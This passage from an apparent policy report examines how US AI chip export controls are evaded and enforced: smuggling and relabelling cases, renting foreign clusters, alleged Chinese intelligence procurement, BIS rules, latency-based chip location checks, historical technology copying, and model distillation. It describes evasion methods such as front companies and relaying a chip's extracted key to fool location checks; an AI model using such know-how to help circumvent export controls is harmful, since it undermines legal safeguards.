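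The test works only if the seller knows who the real buyer is. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a settlement in which Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had supplied about $45 million of design tools and technology to a customer called Central South CAD Center. The customer was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on a US blacklist. Some of the equipment was on the university's campus, and the two organisations shared staff. Checking the delivery address might have exposed this buyer, but a buyer behind a chain of holding companies is much harder to identify.

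Buying through an independent middleman doesn't make the purchase legal either. In November 2026, BIS said the licence requirement had always covered purchases on behalf of a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS told companies to report their own violations, even if they had read the requirement more narrowly.

### Smuggling and the Hao Global case

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators worth at least $160 million. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the funding to China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in US warehouses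 had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company before sending the chips abroad.

If accelerators cost roughly $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 of them. They would provide less than one percent of the computing power at New Carlisle, so this scheme alone could not have supplied a frontier training cluster. But if each copy of a stolen model needs a few dozen chips to run, as Sastry and colleagues guess, 5,300 chips could run about a hundred copies.

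Prosecutors announced the case on 8 December, the same day President Trump said he would allow approved customers in China to buy the H200. Legal sales should make H200s less profitable to smuggle, though they may have little effect on the trade in more powerful chips.

Companies can also evade the controls by sending goods through their foreign subsidiaries. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a blacklisted Chinese company. BIS valued the illegal shipments at about $126 million and imposed a penalty of about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the transaction value. A company that makes a 30 percent profit on a forbidden sale would lose money on average only if its chance of being fined that much were above 15 percent. Prison is probably a stronger deterrent for individual smugglers, if prosecutors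 can reach them.

### Renting a cluster abroad

Renting chips avoids customs. For example, a Chinese developer can sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its training data over the internet and download the finished model. The customer also benefits from the cluster's design without copying it, because the operator has already made thousands of chips work together.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that, until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips that they couldn't import. BIS had advised that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller doesn't send the customer any chips, software or technology.

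A rented cluster is less secure for the customer than a smuggled one. The operator can end the contract, and a government can order it to. The customer also has to put its data and model weights on computers somebody else controls. But renting can provide far more chips than smuggling can, and it doesn't require a new power station.

The best-known company in this business is Megaspeed, based in Singapore. It bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and sold computing capacity to Chinese companies, including Alibaba, one of its financial backers. The US Justice Department is investigating whether it also smuggled chips into China. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. In a statement quoted in Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns After Affair Raises National Security Concerns*, it said it had cooperated with BIS and hired a US law firm to take a census of its chips.

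Counting the chips in the data centres could test the smuggling charge fairly directly, but it couldn't show what customers did with them. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed might have helped a laboratory with links to China's military through Alibaba, which called any suggestion that it serves the military groundless. The newspaper also reported that about $3.6 billion of Chinese government funding had passed through companies associated with the family or business partners of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. Some of the money paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips. But according to Business Standard's *China's intelligence arm ran campaign to acquire advanced AI chips*, the research didn't establish that the military had used the computing power.

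US agencies apparently disagreed about how to handle Megaspeed. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that the Treasury and several other agencies wanted to blacklist the company. Senator Maria Cantwell has asked why the Commerce Department did not act after a classified warning about Megaspeed in May 2026.

### The Chinese ministry's reported chip team

In November 2026, serving and former security officials from Asia, Europe and the United States told the New York Times that China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, had a team dedicated to helping Chinese companies get round the controls (Buckley and Barnes, *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*). The officials said the campaign had lasted at least two years and that the team reported directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. The team allegedly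 helps companies buy and smuggle advanced chips, and collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its suppliers.

All the officials with knowledge of the campaign spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind their account. Chen's published articles support part of it. In April he called for a deeper "struggle against blockades" and said China had to solve the problem of technologies it could not get by "asking, buying or pleading". These remarks show the minister considers the chip controls his agency's business, but they could refer to supporting Chinese research as easily as to smuggling.

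If the account is accurate, a chip seller may be dealing with a state operation that looks like a commercial one. An intelligence service can supply front companies, false documents and money, and can probably replace a middleman who gets caught. Ordinary customer checks are a weak defence against this because they are designed to catch careless or greedy buyers.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

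The reports about the ministry came during a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials allege that she was working with the Chinese ministry and passed information about him to Beijing. She has not responded to requests for comment, and China calls the claims of espionage "pure fabrication".

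Nobody has publicly proved the allegation. Mint reports that officials in Singapore suspect Chinese intelligence recruited her. But Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* says Singapore clarified that it had investigated only Megaspeed's business and had not investigated her over intelligence links. No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation. He told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife but did not name anyone.

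Nvidia's board said on 8 November that it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or the company's confidential information. It appointed outside lawyers to investigate. On 17 November its chair said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, but six days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026) reports that the directors were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, were confident that his return posed no security risk. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

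These judgements are interim. Business Today's *From $950 billion recovery to a fresh sell off* reports that Nvidia has delayed its quarterly filing because the investigation is ongoing, and that Huang is due at a classified congressional hearing on 10 December.

A spy close to a chip company's chief executive could learn, without stealing a file, which customers get chips first, what the next product will do, or how the company plans to lobby. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Mint that Huang would have been a target because of his access to Trump and his influence on chip policy. Huang had lobbied for looser limits on sales to China, but Nvidia had a commercial reason to want them, so his position is not evidence that anyone influenced him.

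### US rules from 2024 to mid-2026

While these allegations accumulated, US policy changed direction several times.

| Date | Measure | What it did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Data centre validated end-user programme | Let approved overseas sites receive chips without a licence for each shipment | Rescinded |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion rule | Limited chip exports by country, set security conditions and controlled some model weights | Never enforced, now rescinded |
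| January 2026 | New policy on sales to China | Allowed case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | In force |
| May 2026 | Guidance on subsidiaries | Confirmed that the headquarters test applied worldwide | In force |
| July 2026 | New status for the United Arab Emirates | Let its government and certain companies receive chips without licences | In force |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Restricted renting to Chinese companies and added licence requirements for several countries | In force |

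BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) presented the data-centre programme as a way to build "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips. An operator gave BIS details of its owners, customers and security, and accepted inspections. If BIS approved, the operator could get more chips without waiting for a new licence each time.

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, created two kinds of approved operator, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A "universal" operator, from the United States or certain allies, could build in most of the world under a single approval, while a "national" operator could build only in specified places. Both had to accept security conditions, including controls at about the level of FedRAMP High, the strict US standard for cloud services.

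The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, initially those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Thieves were unlikely to comply, but the requirement was meant to make owners consider where they stored their weights, since copying them to a foreign server could count as an export.

None of this took effect in practice. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the baseline security conditions. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Those are real drawbacks, but the decision also abandoned what was probably the most serious American attempt to make security a condition of building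 AI data centres abroad.

In January 2026 the US administration eased restrictions on chip sales to China. To get a licence to export the H200, the AMD MI325X or a similar chip, a seller must show that the sale won't reduce supplies for American customers. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen remote users to keep out prohibited ones.

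The volume limit would still let Chinese customers receive up to 500,000 H200s if American customers bought a million. That is nearly a hundred times the likely number in the Hao Global case. The laboratory can confirm that the exporter is sending the chip it declared, but after delivery BIS relies heavily on the Chinese buyer to report who is using it.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November, four days after Huang resigned, BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the supplier knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other restricted countries.

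BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore roughly 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

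At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would need nearly thirteen months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The limit should therefore prevent most frontier training, but it leaves Chinese companies enough computing power for useful experiments or for running many copies of a model.

A company could try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule partly prevents this by counting linked sites together if they share work as a single system. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so the rule would probably count their sites together. Copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so splitting them between unconnected operators looks much easier.

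The supplier also has to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a Chinese company. If the data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, which removes the supplier's incentive not to ask.

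One potentially large exception lets a data centre provide unlimited computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The same accelerators can train a language model, so somebody has to check that the customer isn't using them for that, but the operator may not be able to see what the customer's program is doing.

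The rule also covers chips that data centres already have. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator that starts renting too much capacity to a Chinese company needs authorisation even if it bought its chips lawfully years ago. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS argues that such a change of use counts as a "transfer" of the chips within the country, which it has the power to control. One objection is that the chips haven't moved and still belong to the same company. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule, especially since the agency had asked Congress for a new law.

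That law was to be the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly let BIS control access to chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The new Congress could reintroduce it. Until then, foreign operators may wonder whether a court would uphold the rule, although the 2018 export control law rules out the usual way of challenging a regulation in court.

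The rule also makes smuggling and the use of stolen designs harder. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports monthly to BIS on the chips. Malaysia is also planning its own checks, and its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

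A chip manufacturer now needs a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". This makes a stolen accelerator design harder to use, though a front company might get round the check by presenting the design as its own. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese designer Sophgo in 2024 after a chip Sophgo had ordered appeared to match a part in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

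### What a Gulf site has to do

The United Arab Emirates shows how these rules combine. It wants to host some of the world's largest AI clusters, including a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and can offer American developers money and electricity. In July 2026 BIS allowed the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without individual licences. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule requires a licence for everyone else, because the exception covers only transactions in which every party is approved.

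An approved operator in Abu Dhabi must still follow the rule on remote access. Suppose it installs 50,000 accelerators and rents most of them to an American developer. Before delivery, Nvidia or the server maker needs evidence that the operator checks who owns and controls its customers. If a Chinese company later asks for 2,000 of the chips, the operator must get authorisation before agreeing. It can't avoid the requirement by renting out 700 chips in each of three linked buildings, or by renting them all out to a local company that trains models for the Chinese one.

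These conditions govern who uses the chips. The November rule contains much less on how well the operator must protect the cluster, and BIS used it to formally abolish the data-centre programme, its security conditions and the control on weights. An operator could apparently comply with the remote-access rule and still have security that a criminal gang could defeat.

Individual export approvals may be stricter. When the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in November 2025, it said the company would have to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements. The full terms are not public, so outsiders can't compare them with RAND's security levels. An American developer would be sensible to put its own requirements in the contract, such as isolated management networks and a cap on outgoing data.

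Even a well-protected site abroad is subject to its host government's authority. That government controls the police, the courts and often the electricity, and it can pressure employees and their families. A friendly state can also have a capable intelligence service with its own interest in AI. The developer may find it harder to vet local staff, or to retrieve its hardware if relations deteriorate. Sites in the Gulf also face a military risk. Abu Dhabi, for example, is well within range of Iranian missiles.

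A developer can reduce the damage from a theft by training its models in the United States and using the Gulf site to serve a less capable model to customers in the region. But the site needs a copy of that model's weights, so a thief could still steal the finished model there, even if not the methods used to train it.

A Chinese company could also rent computing power in the building that houses an American developer's model. The November rule lets the operator rent the company about 750 H100s' worth without a licence, and BIS can approve more. The company might then have staff, equipment or software in the building, and shared hardware can leak data between customers. Separate halls, staff and management networks would reduce these risks, at some cost to the operator. The simplest protection is a contract that gives the developer the whole building.

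### How chip location checks work

Export controls would be easier to enforce if sellers could locate chips after delivery. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that specialist AI cloud companies based outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where its products are. According to IBTimes UK, Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. At $50,000 each, those would be worth about $5 billion, or less than 5 percent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

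The simplest location check uses a server's internet address, which the operator can disguise by routing traffic through another country. A better check measures how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. The trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the trusted server records the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

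Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip's reply reaches a server t seconds after the server sends its request, the chip can be no more than 200,000 × t/2 kilometres away by fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore places it within 1,000 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Even a signal travelling through the air at the speed of light would need 17 milliseconds for the round trip.

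A smuggler can't make a distant chip respond sooner, but he can try to have another device respond in its place. If he extracts the chip's secret key, he can put the key in a small device in Singapore and send the chip to China. The timing check therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key from an owner who can take it apart. Software that runs on the server and reports its location is weaker still, because the operator controls the server.

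Network congestion can also cause false alarms by making a chip look farther away than it is, so the trusted servers have to be fairly close and repeat the test. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network without an internet connection. The most secure sites would cut off outside connections, so their operators might have to accept inspectors instead of remote tests.

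Location checks cannot detect rental, because a chip in Malaysia that serves a Chinese company is still at its declared location. The checks would help most against schemes like Hao Global's, in which thousands of chips permanently leave their declared location. Even then, someone has to investigate the alert, and the seller may be unable to disable the chips.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require restricted chips to have location verification within six months of enactment. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved or tampered with a chip. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill, so it will probably lapse when this Congress ends in January.

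Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" and back doors into chips, arguing that hackers could use them. A location check requires neither. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, which suggests that even a modest check could put off lawful customers. Publishing the check's design so that independent researchers could test it would address some of these worries and show buyers whether the check can do anything besides report the chip's location.

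## What a state gains by copying a rival's computing platform

A state that can't buy, smuggle or rent enough American chips can still try to build its own cluster, and a copied design would give its engineers a target. Linwei Ding promised investors roughly this when he offered to copy and improve Google's platform. How much the design would help depends mostly on what the state already has.

### What a design leaves out

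Engineers can learn things from a rival's cluster design that are expensive to discover by experiment, such as how many chips to connect directly, how to cool them and which network layouts become congested under heavy traffic. They can then skip many failed prototypes, but they still need chips, memory, software, electricity and people who have run a large cluster before.

Chips are the hardest part of a computing platform to get. Designers lay out an accelerator for one factory's manufacturing process, so a state with less advanced factories has to redesign the chip and accept a slower or hotter one. High-bandwidth memory needs its own factories, plus machines that stack and bond its layers.

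In 2018, the Chinese memory company Fujian Jinhua had a new factory and a set of chip designs. US prosecutors said its Taiwanese partner, UMC, had taken the designs from the American company Micron. UMC later pleaded guilty to a trade secrets charge, while a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. The designs were little use to Jinhua after the United States cut it off from American equipment in October 2018. The toolmakers' engineers left and production stalled.

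Software matures through years of use. Nvidia released CUDA, the software programmers use to control its chips, in 2007, and users have been finding its faults ever since. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend accelerators and failed, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training. Those engineers could give DeepSeek more help than a thief would get from stolen documents.

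Electricity is less of a problem for China, which generates more than twice as much as the United States and so can run clusters that waste power.

### How the Soviet bloc copied the System/360

The best-documented attempt to copy a rival's computing platform is the Soviet Union's copying of IBM's System/360, which began in the 1960s. IBM announced the System/360 in 1964 as a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Soviet computers came in many incompatible models, and owners altered them so much that two machines of the same model might not run the same program. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), Soviet planners adopted IBM's design to save time and resources.

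It isn't clear when the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, recalled that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan about ten years earlier. The official history dated the decision to December 1969, when six countries signed a cooperation agreement. They called the result the Unified System (ES EVM, from its Russian initials), also commonly known as Ryad, meaning "series".

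The Soviets and East Germans had a great deal of lawful help in copying IBM's computers. IBM itself supplied much of the software information, and the Soviets owned some legally exported IBM machines, which entitled them to join SHARE, a group of IBM users who exchanged programs. Both countries also obtained IBM computers secretly. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped them more than the hardware had.

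East German engineers tried to copy IBM's physical machine by taking equipment apart, measuring the components and tracing the circuits. They spent at least 7,000 person-years reaching a production prototype. Their ES-1040 was the most faithful of the copies, and the CIA reported that it ran an unmodified IBM operating system.

The Soviets mostly copied IBM's architecture, meaning the instruction set and general organisation of the machine, and built it from their own circuits. IBM's microcode, the lowest level of software, which turns each instruction into steps for the circuits, was practically useless on circuits that ran at different speeds, so the Soviets had to write their own for each early model. Hungarian engineers tried to run an IBM program on the ES-1020 and failed.

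The Soviets also copied Texas Instruments chips, but ran into production problems and had to add a transistor to reach comparable speeds. In the larger ES-1050 they used circuit boards with twelve layers, while American designers rarely used more than four for similar components. The CIA suspected that Soviet designers had read enthusiastic Western articles about such boards and hadn't noticed that American engineers were losing interest. The machine's chips ran extremely hot, and some of the computers barely worked for long periods after installation.

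The Soviet bloc began serial production of its IBM copies in late 1972, about seven years after IBM began producing the originals. A Soviet planning official had spoken of 12,000 to 15,000 machines by 1975, but the bloc made about 1,700. Good chips were scarce, and the military had first choice of them. Installed memory was only about a quarter of what the designers had planned.

### What the bloc gained and lost

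The main benefit to the Soviets of copying IBM's platform was access to its enormous stock of software. They adapted a significant part of it, and their two main operating systems had all the major features of IBM's. But Western experts quoted by the CIA judged that duplicating the operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. Hardware differences caused many small faults, young programmers hated the tedious translation work, and nobody could learn how to test a large system just by reading about it. Some computer operators had to use English dictionaries because the commands were still in English.

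The Soviet bloc avoided risk by copying, because it knew before it started that the design worked and that customers could use it for many different jobs. It also got a common standard across several countries, and eventually made more than 15,000 machines. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a leading computing journal, called the system backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable economic and political importance.

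Copying displaced some of the Soviet Union's own designs. The BESM-6, an original Soviet computer that went into production in 1968, ran about a million instructions a second. The Unified System, the copied series, took roughly another decade to match that speed. Factories also stopped making the Minsk-32, and users had to rewrite its programs for the new machines. Some prominent Soviet scientists had wanted to base the common series on a domestic design, but it is hard to say whether that would have gone better, since Soviet computers also had poor memory, disks and printers.

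Copying also committed the bloc to following IBM. In 1980 the CIA estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers had lagged by about seven years in the mid-1970s, and expected that by the late 1980s the Soviets would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that the American lead ranged from three years in internal memory to more than ten in magnetic storage.

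The Soviet Union's experience is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because its economy would have held back original designs too. The CIA blamed the country's problems in computing on central planning, poor incentives for managers, weak customer support and extreme compartmentalisation of information, which led separate teams to duplicate each other's work. AI companies that adopt the strictest measures for protecting know-how could also end up duplicating work, though to a lesser degree.

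Even a complete foreign factory could produce far less than planned. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a plant in Yerevan that made plated-wire memory, a product the company itself stopped making that year. The documentation was thorough enough for the Soviets to build duplicates. The plant should have produced 180 million bits in its first 18 months but made fewer than eight million, apparently because Soviet metals were too impure.

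### How much East Germany gained from spying

East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used it to estimate the value of two decades of spying.

They matched 151,627 items to 16 industries by keyword. About two-thirds of the items concerned computers and electronics. For each industry they calculated total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of capital and labour. They then tested whether the productivity gap between West and East narrowed faster in industries that had recently received more stolen information, allowing for each side's patents and the initial size of the gap.

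East Germany might have sent spies wherever it expected growth, which would make spying look more useful than it was. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson ran one analysis using only informants who were already active at the beginning, and another of what happened when informants stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as expected if the East Germans kept it to themselves.

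Without its spying, East Germany's productivity relative to the West would have been an estimated 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. This means spying raised it by about 15 percent (1/(1 − 0.133) ≈ 1.15). The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) estimates the return at roughly €10 billion a year.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. In Glitz and Meyersson's working paper of the same name (2017), the average productivity gap of 189 percent would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without spying, which implies that spying raised productivity by two or three percent. The estimated effect was large in electronics, where the gap would have been 562 percent without spying instead of 416 percent.

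Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of intelligence, and industries already close to the West German frontier gained the most. Spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that this made the effort a failure, while Glitz and Meyersson thought the gains outweighed the harm. East Germany still finished the Cold War far behind in electronics, the industry it had spied on most.

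A victim's losses are a poor guide to what the thief gains. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) studied 164 publicly disclosed cases of spying on American companies, with China the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. Revenue and research spending at the targeted companies fell by roughly 40 percent within five years of a successful theft, but not after a failed attempt. Yet the study found no evidence that China gained a larger share of world exports in those industries. This finding is less certain, because Chinese exports also rose where the spying had failed.

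A state might still benefit if its rival does less research. But the revenue losses came mainly in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology probably stays useful for longer. AI developers spend heavily on research, so a leading one might recover from theft faster.

### Whether complex machines resist copying

Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying the most advanced weapons no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though it had far better access to foreign technology than Germany had, including through spying.

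Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that complexity makes advanced technology hard to copy. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli said a jet engine could fail because of impurities in a turbine blade or slight variations in the width of its cooling holes. Stolen plans may be out of date or leave out how to make a material. Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and never written down. It is also spread among so many people that kidnapping one brilliant engineer wouldn't help.

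The political scientist Robert Farley replied in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that many important weapons, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to copy. Because the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technology, he thought guided munitions, which China had mastered, were a better modern comparison than stealth. He also suggested that lawful arms sales and joint production may spread technology more effectively than spying. He further objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else, and the Gillis answered this point in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

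Events since then support both sides a little. In 2019 Mauro Gilli said China's most advanced jet engines still exploded in ground tests, after more than $20 billion of investment in a decade. By 2026, 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports, China's J-20 fighter was entering service with a domestic engine that is more powerful on paper than the F-22's. The engine's reliability is unproven, and 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon* reports that Chinese engines may last only a quarter as long as Western ones. But the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimates that China was making about 120 J-20s a year by 2025. This doesn't refute the Gillis, who had allowed that some countries would catch up with time and effort. But the delay was shorter than their tone implied.

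Like the battleship *Dreadnought*, a training cluster is in some ways easier to copy than a stealth fighter. Much of the design is an arrangement of servers, cables and software that other companies also make. Faults also do less damage. If a chip fails, the operator loses some time and restarts from a checkpoint, whereas a failed engine can destroy an aircraft. Gilli and Gilli's argument that complex technology is hard to copy applies much better to making the chips, where a tiny impurity can ruin a whole batch.

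### Huawei's clusters

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators with optical links. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 accelerators.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
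| High-bandwidth memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Power per petaflop | 1.9 kilowatts | 0.8 kilowatts |

Huawei's 384-chip system is faster overall than Nvidia's 72-chip system, but each of its chips is less than a third as fast, and it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computation. These figures are based on theoretical speeds, and keeping 384 chips busy is harder than keeping 72 busy, so Huawei's disadvantages in speed per chip and electricity use are probably larger in practice.

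In September 2025 Huawei announced a successor, the Atlas 950, which would join 8,192 newer chips in 160 cabinets and was planned for the end of 2026. By Huawei's own figures, about 23 GB200 racks would match its speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia also planned to replace those racks with a faster generation in 2026.

The larger problem is how many chips China can make. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Together, their speed on 16-bit numbers would match that of roughly 470,000 H100s, or a bit more than half of the New Carlisle cluster. Memory may limit output even more. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei was still using high-bandwidth memory that Samsung had made before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, aimed to mass-produce a type of this memory called HBM3 in 2026,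 four years after the Korean company SK Hynix did.

### Lithography machines and former Google engineers

Only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and China's factories can't buy them. The factories instead use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced extreme ultraviolet light, but had not made a working chip. The team had reverse-engineered ASML's machines and used parts from older ones, and some recruits worked under false names. The mirrors were particularly difficult because ASML gets its own from the German company Zeiss. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close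 to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Engineers can also use their experience to design their own chips at a new company. Yanggong Yifan, who had worked on Google's TPUs, started the chip company Zhonghao Xinying in 2018. The company says its TPU-style accelerator is about one and a half times as fast as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. That would be respectable for a small company, but it is well short of the current frontier.

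| Effort | Documented or alleged theft | Lawful copying | Original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's clusters | US charges in 2020 over older technology such as router code, which Huawei denied; no known case over its AI clusters | The general approach of joining many accelerators into one system | Ascend chip designs, optical network |
| CXMT's memory | A 2025 conviction in Seoul over Samsung's technology, and charges against ten more people | Patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German company | Later development of its manufacturing process |
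| EUV machine | No known court case over the prototype | Study of second-hand machines; hiring, if nobody brought secrets | Chinese research on light sources and optics |
| Zhonghao Xinying | No known case | Ideas from Google's published TPU papers, general experience | Its own accelerator |

The memory case is closest to the Gillis' argument about tacit knowledge. South Korean prosecutors allege that a former Samsung researcher copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. No limit on outgoing data would have stopped that. If the allegation is true, the knowledge was less tacit than it seemed, because someone had written it down in enough detail to be worth copying.

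In 2019 a California court also awarded ASML $845 million for theft by XTAL, a company that former ASML employees had started. That case concerned software for preparing chip patterns, so it doesn't show how the Shenzhen team built its prototype. Huawei's clearer legal problem is how it got its chips, since the ones TSMC made for Sophgo suggest evasion of export controls rather than design theft.

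### Copying a model's answers instead of its cluster

Distillation means training a model on a rival model's answers. It lets a developer copy some of the rival model's abilities without copying the cluster that trained it. If the answers include step-by-step reasoning, the new model can learn some of that too.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models. Three US agencies made broader accusations in September.

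DeepSeek had already answered part of this in material published with a 2025 *Nature* article. It said it had trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added other models' answers, though some of the pages contained text that OpenAI's models had written. That answer doesn't cover its later models. Critics of the American companies note that those companies also trained on other people's books and websites without asking, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies. This is a fair point about consistency, but it isn't evidence that the distillation didn't happen.

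Sixteen million exchanges with a model, at 2,000 tokens each, would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation with 32 billion tokens can improve a model's reasoning or coding, but the developer must first train a good base model, which requires a cluster.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief treats distillation as automated theft and links it to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The article quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, saying that GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. It offers no specific evidence that Z.ai used distillation to build the model, and it promotes the kind of secure communications its author's company is building.

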